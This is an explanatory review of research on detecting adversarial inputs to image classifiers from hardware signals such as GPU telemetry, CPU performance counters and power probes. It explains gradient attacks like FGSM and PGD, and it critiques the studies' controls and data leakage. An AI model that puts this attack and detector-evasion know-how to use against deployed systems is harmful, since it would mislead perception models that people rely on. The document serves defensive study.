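# Do adversarial inputs change the hardware load of a neural network? The evidence and its limits as a defence

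## How an altered input could change what the hardware does

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The standard case involves an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Changes too faint for a person to notice make it put a photograph in the wrong class. Most methods for detecting such inputs examine the picture or the numbers inside the network. In the 2020s several research groups instead monitored the processor's event counters, its power draw, or the electromagnetic field around it. They hoped that an adversarial input would change the hardware load, meaning the time, energy, memory traffic and processor utilisation the network requires.

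A monitor of this kind needs no access to the model's internals. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) give the example of a company that builds a vendor's compiled perception software into a driver-assistance camera. The company owns the device and can attach a probe to it, but its licence does not allow it to inspect the model.

### Adversarial inputs and the standard attacks

A neural network computes in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. Anyone who has the weights can also keep them fixed and calculate how the loss would change if each pixel in an input image became slightly brighter. This calculation gives a gradient, which contains one number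 for every pixel value.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the legitimate input (an unaltered picture of the kind the model is meant for), y its correct label, θ the weights and J the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever way raises the loss. The added pattern is called the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) and many other reviews reproduce an example in which a classifier labels a panda as a gibbon after a change of about one brightness step in 256.

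Such small changes work because they add up. If a neuron has n inputs and its weights have average size m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the neuron's sum by ε·m·n. For a 32 × 32 colour picture, which has 3,072 values, the shift is about 0.31 when ε and m are both 0.01. Random noise of the same size raises the sum at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of the effect cancels out. If the weights are all of equal size, the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or about 0.0055, which is some 55 times smaller. Random noise also helped less in training. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained on pictures with random shifts of ±ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM inputs, while training on FGSM inputs reduced the error to 17.9%.

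Three other attacks recur in the hardware studies:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small FGSM-like steps and, after each, pulls the picture back to within ε of the original.
- DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest boundary between two classes lies and moves the picture just across it.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest change that still produces the wrong class, and takes far more computation than FGSM.

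All of them use gradients, so the attacker needs the model or a copy that imitates it.

### The operation count does not depend on the picture

Most image classifiers consist largely of convolution layers. A convolution layer slides small square filters over its input and, at each position, multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights. With an output of height H and width W, filters of K × K, C_in input channels and C_out output channels, a standard layer performs

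H × W × K × K × C_in × C_out

multiplications. No pixel value appears in the formula. A layer near the start of ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, has a 56 × 56 output, 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels on each side, which gives 56 × 56 × 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 115,605,504 multiplications. It reads the same 36,864 weights and writes the same 200,704 outputs for a panda, for the same panda with an FGSM perturbation, and for a blank grey square. Some networks do vary their computation, for instance by stopping early on easy inputs, and attackers can exploit that. For an ordinary classifier, though, the sensible starting expectation is that an adversarial input costs exactly what its original cost, and any difference has to come from the values passing through an unchanged sequence of operations.

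### How values still reach the hardware

The most general route is bit switching. When a multiplier receives a new number, each wire whose bit differs from the previous one has to charge or discharge, and that takes energy. Engineers write this as

dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

The chip's design sets the capacitance, and its power management sets the voltage and frequency. Activity, the share of the circuit that switches in a given cycle, depends on the data. The chip also draws static power. *Energy Calculus* (2026) describes how graphics processors (GPUs) draw it whenever they are on, whatever they are computing.

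Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, measured an extreme case by having an Nvidia A100 GPU multiply matrices of 16,384 × 16,384 entries, once with a single repeated value in each matrix and once with random values. Average power rose from about 239 to about 398 watts, or 67%, for the same list of operations. On a CPU, the same change raised power by 19%, with almost no change in running time. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, tried a wider range of patterns on an A100 and changed its power by almost 40%, while the running time stayed constant at the level of microseconds. Matrices with more zeros drew less power, and so did sorted ones, but putting zeros into an already sorted matrix could raise the power. They suspect bit switching is the cause but had not yet tested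 that. Even for one matrix multiplication, then, it is hard to predict whether a change of values will raise or lower the power.

None of these matrices resembles the difference between a picture and its adversarial version, which could have a much smaller effect on power. Bhalachandra and colleagues attributed about 40% of the GPU's power to the path that data takes from memory through the arithmetic units. By a rough calculation, if a perturbation changed the switching there by 1%, total power would change by about 1.6 watts out of 398. Gregersen and colleagues saw their readings shift by up to 10 watts just because their cloud session had moved to a different machine.

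There is also a theoretical case for expecting no effect. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images on small devices, proves that average power stays within a narrow band whatever the image shows, provided the GPU is always saturated. But the proof covers only inputs that don't change how much power the GPU draws at saturation, and Gregersen and colleagues saw that power change on a GPU at 98.5% utilisation.

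The values being multiplied can also affect how long a computation takes. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training language models, includes a test in which an Nvidia B300 GPU took 24.7 milliseconds for a multiplication with ordinary random weights and 19.4 milliseconds when the weights were all zero. One possible reason is that a GPU lowers its clock speed at its power limit, and values that switch fewer bits use less power, which lets it run faster. The test was a single run, and the developers recorded neither power nor clock speed. They do not conclude that the chip skipped the zeros.

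Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative sum with zero, so a large share of activations are zeros and their products contribute nothing. An ordinary GPU multiplies them anyway; Bhalachandra and colleagues found no sign that the A100 skipped work when an input was zero. Certain accelerators, chips designed specifically for neural networks, do skip these multiplications, so their amount of work depends on the image. If half the inputs to the ResNet-18 layer above are zeros, such a chip performs about 57.8 million multiplications. A perturbation that raised the share of zeros from 50% to 51% would remove another 1.2 million, or 2% of the remaining work. Energy use would not necessarily fall by the same proportion, because moving data takes more energy than arithmetic, as *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) points out, and a chip may still fetch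 the zeros it does not multiply. Also, nothing in the FGSM formula favours more zeros over fewer.

Finally, an altered input could change a program's branches and memory accesses, because a program can choose its path based on a value or use a value as an address. A standard convolution does neither, but a language model uses each word fragment to look up a row in a large table. In *TranScope*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) compared texts like a model's training data with unfamiliar ones. Running times agreed to within 1.2%, but the numbers of address look-ups and cache misses (requests for data that was not in the fast memory close to the processor) differed, and BERT language models drew 2.6 to 4.5% more power on unfamiliar text. The researchers attribute this to familiar text using rows that lie close together in the table. They report a similar separation for vision transformers,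 which look up no words, so the table cannot fully explain the effect. A more serious limitation for the present question is that all of these inputs were legitimate.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2021), in *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring*, hypothesised that adversarial inputs activate different neurons and so alter the load on the GPU. Research often treats this as one claim, but it can mean at least three things. Adversarial inputs might load the GPU more or less than legitimate ones on average. Their hardware measurements might not match those typical of the class the model predicted. Or a single measurement might be enough to flag a single input, which is what a working defence usually needs.

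The idea of a class mismatch comes from Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2023), in *EMShepherd*. They reasoned that pictures of different classes activate a network differently and so leave different traces, a trace being a series of physical measurements taken during one inference (one run of the network on one input). In their example, a Carlini-Wagner attack makes the network classify a sandal as "trouser". Maps of the regions that drove the decision did not resemble those of real trousers, and they differed more from those of real sandals with each layer. Such a mismatch can occur without any difference in average energy use. If sandals drew more power early in the run and trousers drew more late, with equal totals, a sandal classified as a trouser would use a normal amount of energy, but its trace would have the wrong shape for a trouser.

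Adversarial inputs can change a chip's average power draw by too little for a single reading to reveal an attack reliably. A hypothetical chip might draw an average of 100 milliwatts on legitimate inputs and 101 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 10 for each. After 10,000 measurements of each kind, the difference between the averages would be about seven times its standard error, far beyond chance. But if a detector used a single reading and its threshold were set to wrongly flag 1% of legitimate inputs (its false positive rate), it would catch only 1.3% of adversarial ones.

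Another common score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector scores a random adversarial input above a random legitimate one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The imaginary chip reaches 0.53. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, a detector with a respectable AUC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds a real system needs. A camera that classifies 30 frames a second produces about 2.6 million inputs a day, so a false positive rate of 1% would mean nearly 26,000 false alarms a day.

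Averaging many readings can make altered inputs easier to distinguish from legitimate ones, but this doesn't necessarily help a defender. If each score were the mean of 150 independent readings, the chip's AUC would rise to 0.81. Paul and Zuzak ran a similar test on a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip). The power traces of one legitimate and one PGD picture looked nearly identical, but averages over 150 traces from different pictures in each group visibly differed. They point out that an attacker typically submits an altered input only once. A defender could rerun that input to reduce electrical noise, but the averages also smoothed out natural differences between pictures, which rerunning a single picture cannot do.

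### Instruments, from coarse to fine

Management telemetry is the easiest source to use because it needs no extra equipment. The device's own software reports utilisation, power, temperature and clock speed. Zoppi and Ceccarelli obtained a reading from Nvidia's tool about every 30 milliseconds, and a fast GPU can classify several small pictures in that time. Bouhlal and Brust sampled every 10 milliseconds on an Nvidia board for embedded systems in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*.

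Hardware performance counters are registers inside a processor that count low-level events such as cache misses and branches. Kalyanapu and colleagues report 263 publicly documented events for a core of Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors. A core can count only a few of them at once, so measuring many events takes repeated runs. Other programs on the machine can also add to the totals.

Power and electromagnetic probes record how an inference proceeds in much finer detail. They use a side channel, a physical or timing by-product of a computation that reveals something about it. Paul and Zuzak placed a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line and recorded the voltage across it in enough detail to examine the network's last layer separately. Ding and colleagues measured the electromagnetic field around an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, without an electrical connection to it.

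Counters inside an accelerator measure the network's arithmetic most directly. They can count the zeros each layer produces or the multiplications the chip carries out. These counts are nearly a summary of the activations, but the chip's designer has to build in the counters.

### Controls

Finer instruments also pick up more differences that have nothing to do with an attack, so a study's results depend heavily on what it compares its adversarial inputs with. One necessary comparison is random noise of equal size, where the experimenter adds +ε or −ε to each pixel value, choosing the sign by coin toss instead of from the gradient. Both altered pictures are then equally rough, but usually only the adversarial one fools the model. Gregersen and colleagues found that randomising the lowest bits of matrix entries raised a GPU's power, so faint noise of any kind might have a measurable effect.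 A detector that flags both pictures has found altered pixels, which a simple check of the image could also find.

Legitimate inputs that the model gets wrong are just as important, above all for class mismatch. A classifier with 90% accuracy misclassifies one ordinary picture in ten, and an unaltered picture of a sandal that it labels as a trouser might leave the same contradictory trace as an attacked picture. If a study calculates its false positive rate only on pictures that the model classified correctly, the rate may be too low. A detector that also flags ordinary errors may still be useful as a general error alarm, but it would not be evidence about attacks.

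The order of measurement can create a false difference between original and altered pictures. Bouhlal and Brust at first ran all the pictures of one kind before starting on the next, and noticed that the GPU warmed up and memory filled over time. A detector trained on such data can separate the groups by temperature alone. They switched to taking one original and one picture from each type of alteration in turn, and cleared the memory after every inference. Gregersen and colleagues used a single machine and discarded the first half-second of each recording. Interleaving the pictures protects against more than these simpler precautions do, because slow drift then affects every group alike, even when its cause is unrecorded.

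## GPU readings across 14 attacks and 12 models

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to detect adversarial attacks from GPU telemetry in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*. They assumed that an attacker had installed malware in a self-driving car, for instance through an over-the-air software update. The malware intercepts each camera frame and alters it before it reaches the neural network that chooses the steering angle. The researchers expected a spike in resource use because the malware has to compute its perturbations on the car's own hardware.

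They ran five attacks against three driving models on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti and compared prediction time, GPU memory and GPU utilisation with and without each attack. An attack counted as successful if it moved the steering angle by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. These are the results for a model called Epoch:

| Attack | Success rate | Extra time per frame | Extra GPU memory | Extra GPU utilisation |
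|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 59.2% | 42 ms | 50.6% | 36% |
| Opt | 91.2% | 105 ms | 50.9% | 32% |
| AdvGAN | 100% | 5 ms | 4.0% | 1% |
| Opt, universal | 100% | −0.07 ms | 0.4% | 1% |
| AdvGAN, universal | 99.8% | −0.13 ms | 0.2% | 1% |

IT-FGSM repeats the FGSM step five times, and Opt searches for a small perturbation in up to 100 steps. AdvGAN uses a second network, trained in advance, to generate a perturbation for each frame. The universal attacks compute one pattern beforehand and add it to every frame.

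Only the two attacks that calculate gradients for every frame put a heavy load on the GPU, and Deng and colleagues attribute the overhead to those calculations. During the universal attacks, the GPU processed altered frames that fooled the model almost every time, yet the prediction time changed by less than 0.2 milliseconds. The other two models showed the same pattern. This was a small test of whether adversarial inputs themselves change the load, and at this resolution they had no meaningful effect. A monitor of this kind might catch malware that computes its attacks on board, although the researchers reported only overheads and no detection or false alarm rates. It would miss a sticker on a road sign or any picture altered on another computer.

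### Measuring the pictures without the attack

Zoppi and Ceccarelli generated all their adversarial pictures in advance, so any change in the GPU's readings had to come from the pictures or from the way the experiment handled them. They did not reproduce the spikes that Deng and colleagues had seen, and memory use stayed constant while a model was running. They suggested that the spikes might have appeared because Deng and colleagues had trained their models on adversarial examples and were running defences during the attacks. A simpler explanation, and the one that fits Deng and colleagues' own account, is that the attack and the driving model were sharing a GPU.

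The experiment used three standard image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, and STL-10 contains colour photographs of 96 × 96 pixels. Zoppi and Ceccarelli trained four classifiers on each dataset, ranging from small tutorial networks to ResNet-18 and the much deeper DenseNet.

Eight of the 14 attacks required full access to the model, including PGD, DeepFool, two Carlini-Wagner variants and a close relative of FGSM. The other six did not need that access. They worked, for example, by rotating and shifting the picture, pasting a coloured patch onto it, or trying random changes and keeping the useful ones. A few combinations of attack and dataset were missing because a coloured patch makes no sense on a greyscale digit and one attack crashed on STL-10. The researchers also added all-black and all-white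 pictures as extreme cases.

Nvidia's management tool, nvidia-smi, provided 104 indicators for the study's Quadro RTX 5000. Most were empty or never changed, which left 12 in each row of readings.

In each measurement block, the GPU classified pictures from a single set for 15 seconds, which yielded about 500 rows of readings. Blocks of legitimate pictures alternated with blocks of adversarial ones, and the researchers ran the full series of attacks 25 to 30 times for each model. They aimed for roughly 800,000 rows per model, half of them from legitimate pictures. The monitoring took more than 150 hours in total.

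Zoppi and Ceccarelli alternated the blocks to guard against drift, since the GPU started at about 30 °C and could exceed 60 °C. They also shuffled the pictures within each set, discarded the first and last 50 rows of every block, paused for two seconds between blocks and removed all timestamps from the data.

They then trained a detector on rows labelled "legitimate" or "adversarial". After trying about ten methods, including random forests and logistic regression, they chose a neural network that learns a numerical representation for each discrete value of an indicator. They tested it only on attacks it had trained on, so the results don't show how well it would detect unfamiliar ones.

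### Detection accuracy

Half the rows in each test were adversarial, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. With all attacks pooled, the detector scored above 0.7 on the four MNIST models and reached 0.81 on one. It did clearly worse on photographs. Two of the better CIFAR-10 results were 0.67 for ResNet-18 and 0.65 for DenseNet-121.

Recognising one attack at a time was easier. Most single-attack scores on MNIST exceeded 0.8, with peaks above 0.9 for DeepFool and three other attacks. Scores also exceeded 0.9 on three of the four CIFAR-10 models for the Carlini-Wagner variant that limits the largest change to any pixel. Other combinations of model, attack and dataset stayed below 0.6.

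The pooled scores include the all-black and all-white pictures, which the detector usually recognised with very high accuracy. This confirms that GPU readings can reflect the content of a picture if the difference is big enough, but it also raises the pooled scores. These pictures made up about an eighth of the adversarial rows, so a detector that caught all of them and flagged nothing else would score 0.56 without detecting any attacks. The MNIST results and the 0.67 for ResNet-18 are well above that level, but a pooled score just under 0.6 would be very weak evidence.

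Even an accuracy of 0.67 is far too low for a usable alarm. If the detector was equally accurate on attack and legitimate readings, it wrongly flagged 33% of the legitimate ones. If one reading in a thousand came from an attack, only about 0.2% of its alarms would be correct. With an accuracy of 0.9, the share would still be under 1%.

Zoppi and Ceccarelli also ranked the indicators by information gain, which measures how much an indicator reduces uncertainty about whether a row is adversarial, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Power draw ranked first by a wide margin, but all the scores were low. For comparison, a detector that correctly classifies 67% of the rows in each group would score about 0.09.

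Attacks were easier to detect on digits than on photographs. Zoppi and Ceccarelli believe this is because the models for photographs have more features and weights, which makes a change harder to detect with such coarse readings. But one of their CIFAR-10 models was a tutorial network with only two convolution layers, and one of their MNIST models was a ResNet, so it's not clear that model size explains the gap.

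Another possible explanation is the images themselves. An MNIST digit has a largely uniform background, which many attacks make uneven. Gregersen and colleagues found that a GPU drew less power for matrices with more zeros, so a faint pattern across hundreds of identical pixels may change the power more than the same pattern on a photograph, where the pixels already vary. If so, random noise of equal size would probably have triggered the detector too, but the experiment did not include that control.

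### Failed attacks were just as detectable

Many of the attacks had little effect on the classifiers. Rotating and shifting the pictures barely lowered the models' accuracy, and PGD made little difference to seven of the 12 models. Zoppi and Ceccarelli therefore prepared two sets of pictures for each attack, one with every altered picture and one with only the pictures that had fooled the model, repeated until the set was as large as the original.

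The detector's pooled accuracy was nearly identical for the two sets, and for individual attacks it rarely differed by more than 0.1. The researchers conclude that the GPU behaves differently during any attack, even if the model still gives the right answer.

This comparison is of little use for some attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attacks pushed the models' accuracy below 10%, so nearly every altered picture was a success and the successful set was almost the same as the full set. Weak attacks are more informative because most of their altered pictures left the classification unchanged. If the detector had been responding to misclassification, its accuracy on the full set for these attacks should have fallen towards 0.5. The margin of 0.1 doesn't entirely rule this out, because where accuracy on successful pictures was only 0.6, it could have dropped to 0.5, the level of guessing, without exceeding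 the margin.

Still, the result counts against class mismatch as the explanation, since the network classifies the picture correctly when an attack fails. The result fits better with a detector that responds to altered pixels. Such a detector might also respond to harmless changes, such as image compression or sensor noise in poor light, which Zoppi and Ceccarelli did not measure.

Repeating the successful pictures may have introduced a difference unrelated to the perturbation. If an attack fooled a model with 500 of 10,000 pictures, the GPU would process each of those 500 twenty times, and classes that are easy to attack would appear more often than usual. The detector could then be recognising the unusual mix of pictures instead of the perturbation.

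### Rows from one block in both training and test data

A more basic problem is that the researchers shuffled the rows before splitting them into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Each 15-second block had about 400 rows left after trimming, so if all of a block's rows were used, about 200 went to training and 120 to testing.

Rows from the same 15 seconds share conditions unrelated to the pictures, such as the chip's temperature and whatever else the computer was doing. Suppose one PGD block happened to draw slightly more power than the blocks around it. The detector could learn from the training rows that this power level means "adversarial" and then correctly label the test rows from the same block, even if PGD had no effect on the GPU. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage between training and test data.

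Alternating the blocks does not prevent this. It keeps adversarial blocks from being hotter on average, but a detector can still learn to recognise individual blocks. Temperature would make that particularly easy if it was one of the 12 indicators, because it rises a lot over a session but changes little in 15 seconds. Power draw was one of them, and it also drifts, because a chip's static power rises as the chip warms up.

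The power sensor adds to the overlap. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested nvidia-smi on more than 70 GPUs. On the Turing generation, which includes the Quadro RTX 5000, the power reading changed only every 100 milliseconds and gave the average over that period. With a new row every 30 milliseconds, about three consecutive rows would contain the same power value. If one of them was in the test set, there was roughly a 75% chance that at least one of the others was in the training set.

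A rough calculation suggests how much leakage could matter. For a given model, each attack had about 30 blocks with the full set of altered pictures, compared with some 960 blocks of legitimate ones. Suppose an attack has no effect on an indicator, which stays constant within each block and varies at random between blocks. The single threshold that best separates the two groups will still have an average accuracy of about 0.58. It will be just as accurate on the test rows, because they come from the same blocks. Pooling all the attacks gives about 480 adversarial blocks, so chance differences matter less and the accuracy falls to 0.52. A neural network with 12 indicators can fit the blocks much more closely than a single threshold can. Leakage may therefore partly explain why single attacks seemed easier to detect than all of them together.

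Leakage probably doesn't account for everything. Every attack had about the same number of blocks, so leakage alone should have raised all their scores by similar amounts. Yet the same Carlini-Wagner variant stood out on three CIFAR-10 models that the researchers measured separately. Something about those pictures probably affected the readings. It may have been the perturbation, or a difference in how the software stored and loaded the files, which can change how quickly a small network receives its next picture.

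Keeping each block entirely in either the training data or the test data would prevent the leakage. Researchers could train a detector on the first 20 rounds of measurements and test it on the last ten, so that no test row had a neighbour in the training data. Zoppi and Ceccarelli released their code and about 10 gigabytes of GPU logs. If the logs include the block boundaries, anyone could repeat the analysis this way without new measurements.

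In a later paper, *On detection latencies of network intrusion detectors*, Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2025) advise leaving out features related to time or order when a detector judges data points one by one, because such features can act as a label. Zoppi and Ceccarelli had removed the timestamps for a similar reason, but a slowly rising temperature contains some of the same information.

### Many pictures in each reading

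Each row of readings covered several small pictures, and Zoppi and Ceccarelli acknowledge that their monitor could not have detected a few adversarial pictures scattered among legitimate ones. A later experiment on an embedded GPU took readings for each picture separately.

Accuracy would also be lower for a single picture than for a reading. If each reading averaged over ten pictures, and natural differences between the pictures were the main source of noise, an accuracy of 0.67 per reading would correspond to about 0.56 per picture, and the peak of 0.81 to about 0.61.

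The researchers argue that coarse readings could still be useful sometimes. A patch on a traffic sign appears in many successive camera frames. Larger pictures also take longer to process, and an average GPU handles only 10 to 30 of them per second. At 30 per second, each row of readings would roughly match one picture, but its power value would cover about three, because a Turing card averages power over 100 milliseconds.

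Some more powerful cards are even less suitable. Yang and colleagues found that the sensors in Nvidia's A100 and H100 covered only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, so one of these GPUs could process an altered picture entirely between measurements. Newer driver software did not make the readings more frequent. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents a faster measuring tool, reports that Nvidia's built-in sensors produce about ten new values per second.

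If an attack lasts long enough, a monitor can combine many readings. If each reading is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 50 readings would be right about 99% of the time. At ten new power values per second, this would take five seconds. That is the most favourable case, and it depends heavily on the errors being independent. If an unrelated temperature change makes a legitimate block look adversarial, most of its rows will be wrong together and voting will not help. Zoppi and Ceccarelli measured accuracy by row, so their results do not show how many whole blocks their detector would have judged correctly.

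Puccetti and Ceccarelli criticise this way of scoring detectors in general, because many data points can belong to one attack and a single correct alarm may be enough to start a response. They propose choosing an acceptable false positive rate and then measuring the delay between the start of an attack and the first correct alarm. For a patched traffic sign, the result would be the number of seconds before the car's detector raised an alarm, at a false positive rate the driver would accept.

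A detector trained on one card may also need adjusting for another. Yang and colleagues compared nvidia-smi with an external power meter and found that nvidia-smi's error was proportional to the power and differed from card to card. The error was usually within 5%, which at 200 watts is up to 10 watts too high or too low. Comparisons on the same card remained reliable, so this does not undermine Zoppi and Ceccarelli's measurements, which all came from one GPU.

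Zoppi and Ceccarelli expected that finer probes could "drastically improve detection accuracy", and they planned to try other monitoring tools. Later research on GPU monitoring suggests that a faster sensor would not be enough. *ShadowScope* (2025), which uses side-channel signals to check whether a GPU is running the right program, describes several obstacles. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and their signals mix. Scheduling and competition for resources stretch or shift parts of a trace, making it hard to match a measurement to a particular step of the program. Memory access can also vary with legitimate inputs, which makes it hard to define a normal trace.

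Puccetti and Ceccarelli also worked with colleagues on a detector that identifies attacks from the activations of the network's hidden layers instead of GPU readings (*Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Observing Deep Features with Structured Data Algorithms*, 2023). This avoids noisy hardware signals but requires access to the model's internals.

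## CPU performance counters: two studies with opposite results

CPU performance counters can record individual events, such as branches or cache misses, for a single program, whereas GPU telemetry covers a whole card over tens of milliseconds. Two research groups used CPU counters to look for adversarial inputs and reached opposite conclusions.

Derasari, Koppineedi and Venkataramani (2020), in *Can Hardware Performance Counters Detect Adversarial Inputs?*, tested inputs altered by FGSM with an ε of 0.01. According to a summary by Bouhlal and Brust, some counters differed by about 1% between legitimate and adversarial inputs, but the differences were inconsistent and statistically irrelevant. Derasari and colleagues found no robust pattern that could separate the two groups.

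In *AdvHunter*, Alam and Maniatakos (2024) reported that their counter-based detector worked across various datasets, network designs and attacks. Bouhlal and Brust give its accuracy as up to 99.25%, using cache misses, while Paul and Zuzak list it as 98.74%. The higher figure is a maximum, so the two may describe different tests. Even at 99.25% accuracy, only about 12% of alarms would be correct if one input in a thousand were adversarial and the detector had the same error rate on clean and adversarial inputs.

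The abstract of *AdvHunter* and these later summaries do not specify the processors, the full set of events or the number of runs per picture. Any explanation for the disagreement therefore has to rely on other experiments and on calculation.

### Flagging unlikely readings

Alam and Maniatakos designed *AdvHunter* for a defender who can submit inputs to a model but sees only the predicted class, not the probabilities or weights. Paul and Zuzak list it as needing no malicious training data. A detector of this type learns the usual counter readings for legitimate inputs and flags readings that differ from these.

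*AdvHunter* does this with Gaussian mixture models. A single Gaussian is the familiar bell curve, with one centre and one width. Readings from legitimate pictures may form several clusters, so a mixture adds up several bell curves:

p(x) = w₁·N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂·N(x; μ₂, σ₂²) + …

Here x is a counter reading, and each curve N has a centre μ, a standard deviation σ and a weight w. The weights add up to 1. The density p(x) is higher where legitimate readings are more common.

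To build such a detector, the defender runs legitimate pictures through the model and records the counter reading for each one. A fitting algorithm starts with a guess at the curves, estimates how likely each curve is to have produced each reading, adjusts the curves accordingly and repeats until they stop changing. The defender then sets a threshold, such as the density that 1% of legitimate readings fall below. When a new input arrives, the detector reads the counter during inference and raises an alarm if the density at that reading is below the threshold.

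As an invented example, suppose legitimate pictures classified as "trouser" cause either about 100,000 or about 112,000 cache misses, perhaps because the dataset contains two styles of trousers. In thousands of misses, the fitted model has two normal curves, each with a standard deviation of 2. One is centred on 100 with a weight of 0.6, and the other on 112 with a weight of 0.4. Flagging every picture with a probability density below 0.0036 would wrongly flag about 1% of legitimate trousers.

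The detector accepts a picture that causes 101,000 misses, which has a density of 0.106. It would also accept an adversarial sandal that caused 101,000 misses. A picture that causes 106,000 misses is three standard deviations from both centres and has a density of only 0.0022, so the detector flags it. A rule that flagged only readings far from the overall trouser average of 104,800 would have accepted that picture.

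### Comparing within the predicted class

The detector in this example uses a separate model for each predicted class, which is possible even if the defender receives only that class. Whether a detector uses separate models could by itself lead to opposite results from the same readings.

In another invented case, bags cause an average of 100,000 cache misses and boots 110,000, with a standard deviation of 2,000 in each class. An attack makes the network label every bag as a boot and every boot as a bag, without changing the number of cache misses. If there are as many bags as boots, the average is 105,000 both before and after the attack, so a comparison of all legitimate pictures with all adversarial ones finds no difference. Within each predicted class, however, the adversarial mean is five standard deviations from the legitimate mean. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would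 catch about 99% of the adversarial pictures.

Derasari and colleagues saw inconsistent differences of about 1%. A comparison that pooled the classes might show roughly this if the attack raised counter readings for some classes and lowered them for others. This is conjecture, because it assumes that Derasari and colleagues pooled their classes and that Alam and Maniatakos did not.

The explanation also requires cache misses to differ a lot between classes, and an earlier experiment gives some idea of how much they do. In *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?*, Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2018) tested whether counters could reveal what kind of picture a network was classifying, which would be a privacy risk. They ran small convolutional networks on an Intel Xeon E5-2690 and read the counters with perf, a standard Linux tool.

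They compared four categories each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, running a t-test on every pair. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. With large samples, a result above about 2 or below about -2 is significant at the usual 5% level. The table shows the size of t for the four MNIST categories. The last two columns are rough calculations based on the cache-miss results. They assume 1,000 pictures per category, as in the standard MNIST test set, and bell-shaped readings with equal spread.

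| Categories | t, cache misses | t, branches | Cache-miss gap in standard deviations | Share detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 21.8 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 5% |
| 1 and 3 | 25.8 | 1.7 | 1.15 | 8% |
| 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 1% |
| 2 and 3 | 40.5 | 2.0 | 1.81 | 22% |
| 2 and 4 | 22.7 | 0.5 | 1.01 | 6% |
| 3 and 4 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 5% |

The last column gives the share of adversarial pictures a detector would catch if each picture kept the cache misses of its original category but received the other category's label. The average number of cache misses differs between every pair of categories, but a detector using a single reading would catch at most about a fifth of the attacks. For categories 1 and 4, it would do no better than flagging pictures at random, and an attacker who knew this could choose such a pair.

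An accuracy of 99% would require a gap of about five standard deviations. If *AdvHunter* reached that accuracy with cache misses, either its readings must have been much less noisy than those from 2018, or something besides the wrong label, perhaps the perturbation itself, must have changed the number of cache misses.

### Averaging over repeated runs

Averaging the counts from several runs of the same picture can reduce noise. If all the variation in the 2018 readings had come from the machine and been independent from run to run, averaging about 25 runs per picture would have increased a gap of one standard deviation to five.

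But reruns cannot remove natural differences between pictures. If those differences accounted for half the variance, even an unlimited number of runs would widen the gap from one standard deviation to only about 1.4. Repetition could therefore explain the disagreement only if machine noise caused most of the variance.

A detector that needed 25 runs for each input would also multiply the computing time by 25, unless it checked only a sample of inputs.

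### Why would cache misses depend on the picture?

Alam and Mukhopadhyay expected pictures of different classes to activate different neurons and so affect the cache and the branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which way a program will go next. Alam and Maniatakos likewise describe *AdvHunter* as monitoring how data flows through the computer during an inference. But an ordinary convolution reads the same memory addresses whatever the picture shows.

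Software that skips zeros would solve this problem, because it could avoid fetching the weights that belong to a zero activation, and the number of cache misses would then depend on the picture. The 2018 results offer little support for this idea, though. A program that skipped whole loops of multiplications would also execute fewer branches, yet branch counts barely differed between the categories. Two of the six MNIST comparisons and one of the six CIFAR-10 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, none by much. Skipping might still have occurred in pieces of code too small to contain branches. Alam and Mukhopadhyay used TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, and reported no zero-skipping.

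The differences between categories may have come from the way they took the measurements, a possibility they do not discuss. They monitored each category separately. If they also ran the categories one after another, anything that changed on the computer between runs could have looked like a difference between categories. Other programs can push the network's data out of the shared cache. The operating system may also place a program's data at different physical addresses each time the program starts, which changes what data compete for the same space in the cache. Both would change the number of cache misses but hardly affect the network's branches, which is the pattern in the table. Running the pictures in random order within a single process would show whether the differences were real.

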